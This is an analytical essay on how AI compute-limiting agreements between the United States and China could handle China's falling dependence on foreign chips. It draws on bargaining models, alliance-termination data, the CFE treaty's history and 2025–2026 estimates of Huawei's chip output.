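# Renegotiation, sunset and adjustment clauses for AI compute agreements as chip dependence falls

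## What an AI compute agreement limits and which clauses let its terms change

An AI compute agreement is a pact in which states limit the computing power they use for AI. None is in force as of December 2026. Researchers have drafted proposals, usually with the United States and China as the leading parties, and the two governments have begun discussing the dangers of AI with each other.

The United States and China would enter an AI compute agreement from unequal positions. Companies in the United States and allied countries make the best AI chips, and China can buy only some of them, but it is learning to make its own. Terms that both sides accept at signing may therefore suit only one of them some years later. A treaty can handle this by expiring, by requiring the parties to renegotiate, or by letting its limits change by vote or formula. It can also keep its terms fixed, at the risk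 that a party leaves.

### Compute, and why states can limit it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. During training, a system learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers in response to data. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic calculations. Most of this work runs on specialised AI chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip from 2022, that would supply the same computing power.

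AI also depends on data and on algorithms, the methods by which developers turn computation into a capable system. Both are easy to copy and hard to see. An engineer can email a training method abroad or take it to a job in another country. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the scale of training through chips, and checking restrictions on AI research by other means, such as interviews. AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a developer at the frontier needs thousands of them. Governments could therefore trace sales, require owners to report their chips, watch for heavy electricity use, send inspectors and listen to whistleblowers. Three million actual H100s would draw about two gigawatts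 before cooling, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. They would be hard to hide at one site but easier to hide across many.

The parties to an AI compute agreement can cap a state's total stock of AI chips, the size or number of its data centres, or the amount of computation in any single training run. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. To support that ban, they would also forbid anyone from gathering more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices, outside a monitored site.

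An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. A small unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, running without a break, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. A state with 3 million H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 operations in under six minutes if it could spread one run perfectly over all its chips, which no state can do. Even without perfect spreading, a cap on the national stock does almost nothing to prevent a run of that size. It limits how many such runs a state can carry out, how large its largest run can be, and how many AI systems it can operate at once. These quantities matter most when two rivals compare their strength, so the rest of the discussion mostly concerns caps on stocks.

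### Who can withhold chips

A handful of companies lead each step of making an advanced AI chip. The American firms Nvidia and AMD design many of the leading chips, using software mainly from Synopsys and Cadence, which are also American, and Siemens of Germany. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips. It needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them. Three American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Tokyo Electron of Japan supply much of the other equipment. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States, make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. China has firms at most of these steps, including Huawei, which designs AI chips, and SMIC, which manufactures them, but they work with older lithography machines. Although the United States doesn't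 control the whole supply chain, it can withhold chips because it controls some steps, applies its export rules to foreign goods made with American technology, and has usually gotten the Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean governments to cooperate.

Chip dependence is the extent to which a state's compute relies on chips, or chip-making tools, that another state can withhold. It gives the supplier bargaining power in a compute agreement and makes the agreement easier to check. Scher and colleagues, for example, rely on the concentrated supply chain to track new chips as they leave the factory. When the dependent state builds its own chip industry, the supplier loses some of its bargaining power and some of its ability to track that state's chips.

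### Why a dependent state signs, and why it later wants more

Suppose state A controls the supply of advanced chips and state B depends on it. They agree that A may run 10 million H100-equivalents and B 3 million.

B has good reason to sign despite the unequal terms, because its outside option, which is what it would get without an agreement, is worse. Suppose that in that case A would build up to 30 million H100-equivalents and refuse to sell to B, which could then obtain only 2 million. A would have fifteen times B's compute. Under the agreement B gets 3 million, and A's advantage shrinks to a little over three to one.

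Some years later, B's factories have improved. Without an agreement, B could now run 15 million H100-equivalents against A's 30 million, a disadvantage of two to one. The agreement still limits B to 3 million against A's 10 million, a disadvantage of more than three to one, so the cap now leaves B proportionally further behind A than open competition would.

B may still have reason to want an agreement, since an unrestrained race may frighten both governments. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, an agreement has a surplus, meaning it is worth more to the two states together than their outside options combined. Some cap would then still leave both better off, perhaps 10 million for A and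 6 million for B. But B has outgrown the division of the gains that it accepted when it was weak. It can ask for a better one, leave, or defect, which means breaking the limits, openly or in secret, while the agreement is in force.

Progress in algorithms creates a different problem for a fixed limit. Scher and colleagues point out that developers get more capability out of the same amount of computation each year, so a limit that looked safe at signing becomes looser in effect even if the number doesn't change. For that reason, their draft lets the parties change the thresholds after it takes effect. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the limits on everyone, while falling chip dependence is a reason to raise B's. A and B could address both by leaving B at 3 million and bringing A down towards it, but A would have to give up chips it already owns, and states have seldom found that easy.

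### The clauses that let terms change

Treaty drafters have several standard ways to change an agreement's terms or end it. The table applies each of them to the invented cap of 10 million and 3 million. The dates, periods and new figures are also invented.

| Clause | What it provides | What it would do to the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited term | The agreement lasts for a fixed period, and then the parties must extend it, replace it or drop it. | The cap runs for five years. Before the fifth ends, A and B must settle what follows. |
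| Sunset clause | The agreement, or one limit in it, ends on a set date unless the parties renew it. | B's limit of 3 million lapses after six years unless both states renew it. The duty to admit inspectors carries on. |
| Scheduled renegotiation | The parties must reopen the terms on dates that they fix when they make the agreement. | A and B bargain over both figures every two years, whether or not either has complained. |
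| Default rule | The text settles in advance what applies if the parties fail to agree at a review or at expiry. | If talks fail, 10 and 3 stay in force. Under another version, both limits fall away. |
| Adjustment | The parties change an existing limit by a procedure in the treaty, and the change binds without new ratification. | A meeting of the parties raises B's limit to 4 million, and the new figure takes effect six months later. |
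| Amendment | The parties change the treaty text, and the change binds only the states that ratify it. | Negotiators agree on 4 million, A's legislature refuses to ratify, and B's limit stays at 3 million. |
| Indexed limit | A limit moves by an agreed formula when a measured quantity moves. | B's limit rises by 1 million for every 2 million H100-equivalents that B's own factories add to their yearly output. |
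| Escape clause | A party may suspend an obligation for a time and remain in the agreement. | B invokes an emergency, runs 4 million for a year, and then returns to 3 million. |
| Withdrawal clause | A party may leave lawfully, usually after a notice period. | B gives six months' notice. When the period ends, the cap no longer binds B, and A has had six months to prepare. |

Real treaties combine these clauses. A limited term with no default rule is nearly a sunset clause, and the effect of scheduled renegotiation depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the limits of 10 and 3 stay in force after a failed review, A can refuse to concede anything in the talks and keep its advantage, at least until B leaves the agreement. If both limits lapse, B's threat to let the talks fail becomes more serious as it opens more factories.

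The clauses also differ in how much the parties must know at the start. An indexed limit requires a formula that will still make sense in ten years and a measure of B's output that B cannot easily distort. The parties can schedule a renegotiation without forecasting anything, but this postpones the hard bargaining until B is stronger.

### Where the United States and China stand in December 2026

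President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced a dialogue on AI between the American and Chinese governments and an agreement on a channel for reporting incidents. Neither arrangement limits compute. *Urgent* (2026), a short notice from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House announced the same two arrangements under the name "super intelligence", which the Trump administration prefers to "artificial intelligence". Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global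 governance".

These talks have not covered chips. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that export controls on chips were not part of the discussion when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert to Chinese officials in New York, days before the state visit. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said Washington expected the dialogue to bring an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, ways to keep human judgment in command, and prompt warning of serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

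Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The most concrete result concerned weapons. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

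In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls with new measures that cover advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the most advanced chip that China may buy under licence is still Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own supply, and judged China "probably many years behind". He has a stake in that judgment because it helps defend the controls. But the low orders weaken the case that China would accept a cap in exchange for access to American chips. A government that is already passing up chips it could buy may not concede much for the right to buy more.

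The two governments have recently used one of the clauses in the table, a limited term, in their trade truce. In September the two leaders extended the truce by two months, as Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported, and whether it continues now seems to depend on their next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Such a short term can work for a tariff truce because either side can restore a tariff within weeks. Data centres and chip factories take years to build, so a government that signed a cap and then saw it lapse would start from behind.

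The drafters of the first compute agreement will therefore have to decide how to handle the years after signature while one side still has chips to withhold. They can schedule changes in advance, by date, vote or formula, which gives the weaker state a reason to wait for better terms. The stronger state then gives up part of its advantage, and both sides can manoeuvre before each change. Or the drafters can write firm terms that are hard to reopen, and risk that the weaker state defects or withdraws once it can make its own chips. The choice between these options, and of the clauses to use, has to rest on bargaining theory and the record of earlier treaties.

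## Why fixed terms fail when one side grows stronger

A compute agreement can fail in two ways as chip dependence falls. The dependent state can outgrow the terms and leave, as state B does. Or the supplier, expecting each later bargain to go worse for it than the last, may refuse to sign or may use its advantage while it still has one. Regular renegotiation can keep the dependent state in the agreement, but it can also make the supplier more likely to refuse, since a duty to reopen the terms every year amounts to a promise that the supplier's share will shrink.

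### How a fixed split breaks down

Suppose an agreement is worth 100 a year to the two states together, in some unit that covers safety, money and influence. Without it, the supplier would get 50 in year 0 and the dependent state would get 20. As the dependent state's chip factories improve, the supplier's outside option falls by 2 a year and the dependent state's rises by 4, so in year t they are 50 − 2t and 20 + 4t. These add up to 70 + 2t, which leaves a surplus from cooperation of 30 − 2t. The surplus starts at 30 and reaches zero in year 15, when cooperation stops being worthwhile.

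Now suppose the treaty fixes the split for good, at 70 for the supplier and 30 for the dependent state. Each state compares payoffs year by year and may leave when it likes. The supplier never wants to leave, since its outside option of 50 − 2t is always below 70. The dependent state's outside option passes 30 after two and a half years, so it leaves in year 3. That year the supplier gets 44 and the dependent state gets 32, a total of 76 instead of the 100 they would have produced under the agreement. The surplus over the full 15 years would have been 240, but the states gain only 84 before the agreement ends.

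Neither government in this example cheats or miscalculates, and both could have worked out the exit date on the day they signed. Sanctions for leaving would only postpone the exit, and a penalty of 4 a year delays it by one year. The supplier also loses from the exit. It drops from 70 to 44, when conceding 2 or 3 would have kept the other state in for a year.

### Why the supplier may refuse

Suppose instead that the two states renegotiate every year and split that year's surplus of 30 − 2t evenly, so each gets its outside option plus 15 − t. The supplier gets (50 − 2t) + (15 − t), or 65 − 3t, and the dependent state gets 35 + 3t. Neither has a reason to leave before year 15, and together they collect the whole surplus.

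The supplier's share falls from 65 in year 0 to 23 in year 14. If the supplier weights all years equally, its share totals 660 over the 15 years, or 44 a year on average. It would still sign if refusing left it with its declining outside option, worth 540 over the same period. But refusing may change the decline, because a supplier with no agreement to honour can tighten its export controls, stop selling chip-making tools, or race for a lasting lead. If refusing would keep its outside option above 44 a year on average, it refuses. For example, a supplier that could freeze its outside option at 50 would collect 750 by refusing, 90 more than by signing.

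These totals are crude. A supplier that cares less about later years would lean towards signing, because it gains most from the agreement at the start. A supplier that looks past year 15 would lean against signing, because by then the agreement would give it nothing, while a frozen 50 would still have value.

### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Two sides can't reach a bargain they would both prefer because one of them will later have a reason to break it, and nobody can stop it from doing so. War destroys things, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses commitment problems to explain why states sometimes fail to reach one.

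In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states bargain over a disputed issue in repeated rounds. In each round the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. The rising state's chance of winning a war goes up after the first round and stays there, so from the second round on it demands everything its new strength allows. The most it can do for its rival is demand nothing in the first round. If the coming loss of power is large compared with the cost of war, one generous round cannot make up for all the bad ones that follow, and the declining state attacks at once. Fearon argues that it attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not fear being attacked later.

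In the model, neither state hides information or wishes the other harm. The rising state would like to promise restraint to avoid a war while it is weak, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong. Fearon also points out that the declining state has a matching commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight in the second round rather than give in, its bargaining power wouldn't fall, and it would have no need to attack in the first round.

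Fearon's historical example is July 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise moderation there, but everyone knew that once it was stronger, Austria would have to tolerate a more aggressive policy. Fearon doesn't claim that this logic caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and their fear of decline made them more willing to gamble.

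### How large a power shift has to be

A rising rival provokes this reaction only under some conditions, which Powell (2006) works out in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and B is the value today of all the prizes. M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each state can secure from period t onward by acting alone, which in Powell's main case means by fighting. State 1 is growing stronger. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight both states give to the next period compared with this one.

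State 1 wants to buy off state 2. In the current period it can hand over at most the whole prize, which is 1. For the future, it can credibly promise only what remains after it has taken what it will be able to secure for itself, which is worth δ[B − M₁(t+1)] today. State 2 acts now if it can secure more than the sum of the two. Rearranged, the condition for trouble is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

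Bargaining breaks down when state 1's power grows by more in a single period than the surplus, which is what the two states would lose by fighting. State 1 can therefore overtake its rival completely without provoking an attack, as long as its power grows by less than the surplus in each period.

Under Powell's condition for preventive war between patient states, if fighting destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, the declining state attacks when the rise in its rival's chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, is larger than d. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the rival's chance of winning must rise by more than 25 percentage points for the declining state to attack.

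The same reasoning applies to the 100-a-year example. The most the dependent state can credibly offer is the entire 100 in year 0 and, in each later year t, everything above its own outside option, an amount equal to 80 − 4t. This totals 800 over the 15 years, or about 53 a year. A supplier able to freeze its position at 50 a year would accept this offer. The shift in power is therefore slow enough for a deal to exist, and the supplier refuses only because the even split gives it 660.

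Powell's condition also suggests that sudden drops in chip dependence matter more than gradual ones. Factories that steadily add output cause a series of small shifts in power. If the dependent state suddenly learned to build its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, the shift might be too large for any promise to cover.

Bargaining becomes harder when the thing that the states divide is itself a source of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights before the war of 1967, where a concession would weaken the state that made it in every later bargain. This is true of chips to some extent, since a supplier that provides chips in exchange for an agreement strengthens its rival. In a 1996 model that Powell discusses, Fearon found that the states never fight so long as small concessions change the balance only slightly. The stronger bargainer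 takes a little more each round, and its rival never finds it worthwhile to resist. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as the loss of a mountain pass, shifts the balance abruptly. Powell then showed that this shift has to be fairly large if war destroys a fixed share of the prize. Yearly shipments of chips look like small concessions in this sense, while selling the tools for a whole factory looks more like a concession that shifts the balance abruptly.

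Fearon's remedy is for the rising state to give up or limit some of its new strength, which removes the reason to attack it. European powers did something similar when states that gained territory let their rivals take compensating gains. In a compute agreement, the nearest equivalent would be to limit the dependent state's capacity to make chips as well as the number it owns. Its factories determine how well it would do without the agreement, and a cap on the chips it owns doesn't stop it from expanding them.

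Powell adds that a state may have reason to act early even without a shift in power, because holding off a rival year after year may cost so much that the state prefers to try to remove the threat permanently. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the indefinite cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A chip supplier that had to outbuild its rival forever would face a milder form of the same choice. An agreement that saved it this expense would have a larger surplus, which favours signing.

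These models concern war, while the most likely early action in a dispute over chips is a tighter export control or a faster race. The logic still applies because it requires only a costly step that locks in an advantage. It is also unclear which side would fear losing ground. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply Powell's argument with the United States as the rising state. If other governments believe that American AI will soon give Washington overwhelming power, they may take preventive action. American promises of restraint would be hard to believe because a penalty that looks heavy today might look trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and because American leaders and their aims could change. Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes easier if rivals doubt that AI would confer such power. In a compute agreement, then, the supplier may expect to lose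 ground in chips while the dependent state expects to lose ground in AI, and each may want to act first. Growing compute can also undermine a pause in AI development even if the gap in capability stays the same, as Gan (2026) finds in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

### Moving the terms as little as possible

Thomas and Worrall (1988) studied a version of the first failure in labour markets in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*. In their model, a firm and a worker agree on long-run wages, but either can leave at any time and trade at the market wage, which fluctuates. The worker dislikes an unsteady income and the firm doesn't mind unsteady profits, so the firm can gain by offering a steadier wage. Under the best contract that neither side would ever break, each market wage has a range of contract wages that keeps both parties in. The contract wage changes only when it is outside the range for the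 current market wage, and then it moves to the nearest end of that range.

Suppose the contract wage is 20, and this year both sides would stay at any wage from 18 to 24. The wage doesn't change. If next year's range is 22 to 28, the wage rises to 22. If the range then becomes 17 to 25, the wage stays at 22. The terms change only when one side would otherwise leave, and only by enough to keep that side.

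*Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (Thomas and Worrall, 2007) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a contract lowers the wage from one period to the next although the firm was in no danger of leaving. The two sides could move a little pay from the earlier period to the later one. Because the worker values steady pay, the firm could do this at a lower total cost and leave the worker just as well off, so the original contract was not the best one available. By the same argument in reverse, the wage rises only if the worker would otherwise quit. If no wage would keep both sides, the contract ends.

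In the 100-a-year example, the rule gives the supplier 70 and the dependent state 30 through year 2. In year 3 the dependent state could get 32 on its own, so its share rises to 32, and then by 4 a year to 76 in year 14. The supplier collects 762 over the 15 years, or almost 51 a year. The totals under each arrangement are as follows.

| Arrangement, years 0 to 14 | Supplier | Dependent state | Together |
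| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | 540 | 720 | 1,260 |
| Fixed 70/30 split, which ends after year 2 | 606 | 738 | 1,344 |
| Yearly renegotiation, even split of the surplus | 660 | 840 | 1,500 |
| Minimal change | 762 | 738 | 1,500 |

A supplier that could hold its position at 50 by refusing would reject the even split but sign under the minimal-change rule. It would have no reason to regret signing later. Even if it could leave in any year and freeze its outside option at that year's level, the remaining years of the agreement would always give it slightly more, on average, than leaving would.

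The dependent state does much worse here. It gets 738, the same as it would get by signing the fixed split and walking out, and only 18 more than with no agreement. The supplier takes 222 of the 240 in surplus. Negotiators would probably have to give the dependent state more than this minimum, if only because a state that is indifferent between staying and leaving may leave over a minor quarrel. They could choose any split that gives the supplier more than it would get by refusing and the dependent state more than it would get by leaving. With the supplier's alternative held at 50, that range is narrow.

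The wage model is also an imperfect guide to treaties. Its proof depends on a worker who dislikes variation. Neither side in the example does, so minimal change and the even split are equally efficient there. The reason to choose minimal change in the example is to get the supplier to sign. The model assumes that each side knows what the other could get elsewhere, but a government can exaggerate what its chip factories will soon produce, or build more of them partly to improve its bargaining position. The rule doesn't settle how often the parties should check whether one of them is about to leave.

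### What happened to military alliances

The best statistical evidence on power shifts and broken agreements concerns military alliances. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) covers 304 bilateral alliances formed from 1816 to 1989. Of these, 105 ended because a member violated or abandoned them early, and 75 because the members negotiated new obligations. Another 47 served their purpose or ran to their agreed end, and 33 ended when a member lost its independence. The remaining 44 were still running at the end of 2001 or had been replaced by a new pact with the same main duties.

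Leeds and Savun measured each state's share of world power every year, using a standard index with six components, and counted an alliance as changed once either member's share had moved by more than 10 percent since signature. They estimated that such a change raised the rate at which surviving alliances ended prematurely by 88 percent, holding other features constant. They reached the same conclusion with thresholds from 5 to 30 percent.

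After a power shift, the estimated rate at which alliances ended early through violation was about two and a half times as high, while the rate at which they ended early through renegotiation showed no clear change. Allies tended to break their promises rather than revise them, which is the first failure. Leeds and Savun's published version, *Terminating Alliances* (2007), also reports that shifts in power make opportunistic abandonment more likely.

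Alliances with a specified duration were 168 percent more likely to end in renegotiation, but not visibly less likely to end in violation. Links to cooperation on other matters, such as trade, cut the rate of violation by 62 percent. Treaties that needed domestic ratification were about 60 percent less likely to end in renegotiation, although that estimate is less certain. Ratification made no clear difference to violations.

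Leeds and Savun acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a clause from the circumstances that led states to adopt it. Governments that link trade to defence, for example, may already be friendlier. Leeds and Savun's index also treats growth and decline alike, so it cannot show whether the rising or the falling ally broke the pact. Allies are also partners against somebody else, while the parties to a compute agreement would be rivals. The second failure cannot appear in data of this kind, because an alliance that a declining state refused to sign never enters the sample.

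### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe is closer to a compute cap, since rivals used it to limit each other's weapons. Signed on 19 November 1990, it set equal limits on the tanks, armoured vehicles, heavy artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. These limits removed a large Soviet advantage in numbers, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty and the Adapted CFE*. The treaty had no end date, according to NTI, an American arms control nonprofit.

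The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the treaty took effect. Limits meant to balance two blocs were now in force with only one bloc left, and former members of the other began to join it. The parties tried to adjust the treaty. In 1996 they removed several Russian districts from the "flank" zone, the northern and southern edges of the treaty area, where special limits applied. In 1999, in Istanbul, they signed the Agreement on Adaptation, which replaced the bloc limits with national and territorial ceilings, as the Kyiv Post explains.

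The adapted treaty never took effect. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified it, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. NATO's members said they would not ratify until Russia withdrew its troops from Moldova and Georgia, as it had agreed to do. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that this withdrawal never happened. When the lower house of Russia's parliament approved the agreement, it urged the other parliaments to follow without delay, according to a statement in the Dutch Treaty Database. Slovenia and the Baltic states, which were not parties to the original treaty, joined NATO in 2004 but could not join the adapted treaty until it entered into force.

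Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007, stopped attending its consultative group in 2015 and formally left in November 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Formally Quits Post-Cold War Arms Treaty With Europe* (2023). NATO's members suspended the treaty in response. The Russian foreign ministry explained the withdrawal by saying that the original treaty had "lost touch with reality" and that Washington had kept its allies from ratifying the new one, Daily Sabah reported.

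That explanation leaves out the troops in Moldova and Georgia. It also exaggerates how much the treaty restricted Russia overall. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced* points out that Russia's total quota was larger than it needed, and that its military objected mainly to the flank limits, which its deployments in the Caucasus regularly exceeded. The 1999 text would have raised those limits considerably.

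The case fits the theory only in part. Russia left after losing ground since 1990, while NATO, which had grown stronger, was content with the old limits. The dependent state in the 100-a-year example leaves because it has become stronger. But in both cases, the terms no longer matched the balance of power, and the party that wanted new ones could not get them. The procedure made this worse because every party had to ratify the adaptation, and the 1990 limits stayed in force in the meantime. NATO's members could therefore hold out for the troop withdrawals, with little harm to themselves, until Russia suspended the treaty.

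A compute agreement could repeat the mistake in its definitions. If it set one cap for China and another for the United States and its allies combined, a state with large data centres would immediately upset the balance by joining or leaving the American side. Both governments would then need a new bargain, even if neither had built more chips.

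## How fast China's dependence on foreign AI chips is falling

How soon China would outgrow a compute cap depends on how many AI chips it can make. Counted in units, its dependence on foreign suppliers is falling fast. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, or 34 percent of the market, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 percent. Four other Chinese makers (Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon) together had another 19 percent. These figures are from the market research firm IDC, as reported in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said its share was about 95 percent before the export controls, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

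China has much further to go when chips are counted by compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's output for the year comes to 23 million. Huawei's share of the two companies' combined compute is less than 4 percent, and at most 6 percent at the edge of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. American supply is larger still, because Google and Amazon also design AI chips. Other Chinese makers add to Huawei's supply, but by less than they planned. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a congressional committee that Cambricon aimed to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, but the company's 5 percent share in IDC's count implies about 100,000 for the first half.

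### The estimates for 2025

Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reported that in mid-2025, US government sources expected Huawei to make about 200,000 Ascend chips that year, while others projected 700,000 or more. Most of the difference came from dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made by TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei had obtained them through two obscure Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, despite US rules against it. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the total at nearly three million dies. The higher forecasts added these dies to what SMIC could make.

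The higher estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip output were right. IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei chips in the first half of the year, and Epoch AI's full-year figure is four times the government's. In December 2025, McGuire deliberately assumed a high figure of 800,000. His main conclusion still holds, because even 800,000 chips would have given Huawei only about 5 percent of Nvidia's compute that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis was wrong for a different reason. It expected Huawei to have plenty of dies but to run short of fast memory, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and so to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI now estimates that Chinese firms had bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before the United States restricted it. At eight stacks per chip, that would be enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's leading 2025 model, the Ascend 910C.

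The low estimate may still have been closer to what China could make on its own, because a teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Many of those who make these estimates have a stake in them. The Commerce Department runs the export controls, and a low figure for Huawei makes them look effective. Nvidia wants to sell in China, so it gains when Huawei looks strong. Huawei's Eric Xu claims that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's first-half count conflicts with his claim, unless his figures cover later months. McGuire and Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, both argue for keeping the controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) puts Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's compute in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, the same percentages as McGuire's aggressive case, so the two estimates are probably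 not independent. Epoch AI doesn't sell chips, but it takes its memory forecasts from SemiAnalysis, which sells research to the industry.

### Memory, factories and lithography

Huawei's biggest shortage in 2026 is memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out this year, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, only recently began producing HBM in quantity. Huawei has responded by splitting its newest chip, the Ascend 950, into two versions. About 750,000 chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can already supply, which is adequate for some of the work of running AI systems. Another 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The remaining 510,000 or so, including the older 910Cs, need foreign memory from the stockpile or from smugglers. They account for roughly 380,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents Huawei is making this year, so without foreign memory its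 output would be closer to 500,000.

Chan calls chip fabrication the main near-term bottleneck. US and allied controls keep ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China, so SMIC prints fine circuits by exposing each layer several times on older equipment, which spoils more chips and costs more. Chan cites a plan to raise advanced production from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers (the discs that factories cut into dies) within two years. He gives these as yearly totals, which conflicts with SemiAnalysis's estimate that SMIC alone could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025. If SemiAnalysis is right, SMIC could make far more Ascend dies than Huawei has memory for. Huawei's decision to ship half its 2026 chips with slower memory also suggests that memory is the tighter limit.

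Memory should limit Huawei less by 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's supply of usable HBM to fall from 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's chips go from about three times as much computation per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's to nine times as much. This is because Nvidia will by then mostly be making the Rubin Ultra, a new chip that Epoch AI expects to carry much less memory than first reported. The weaker performance of Huawei's chips will then increasingly hold it back, though a Chinese breakthrough in lithography could improve that performance. Chan notes that SMIC is testing a domestic lithography machine of the older type and that a Shenzhen laboratory has built an extreme-ultraviolet prototype, but he thinks commercial use is probably years away, and Epoch AI doesn't expect it before 2030. Huawei plans to improve its Ascend chips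 from 2030 by stacking layers of circuits on top of each other.

Software holds China back too. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, the Chinese developer DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Ascend chips, so it went back to Nvidia. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese chips account for the majority of sales but not of the most demanding work. In September, Huawei brought the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters but admitted that it can't meet demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

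### How policy changes the trend

The US government has repeatedly changed its policy on which AI chips can be sold to China. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls, and in July it promised to grant them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In December President Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export office, BIS, put this into effect in January. It limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume that American customers receive.

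Few H200s reached China at first. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing also restricted imports. It approved them case by case, and companies had to keep most of their American allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

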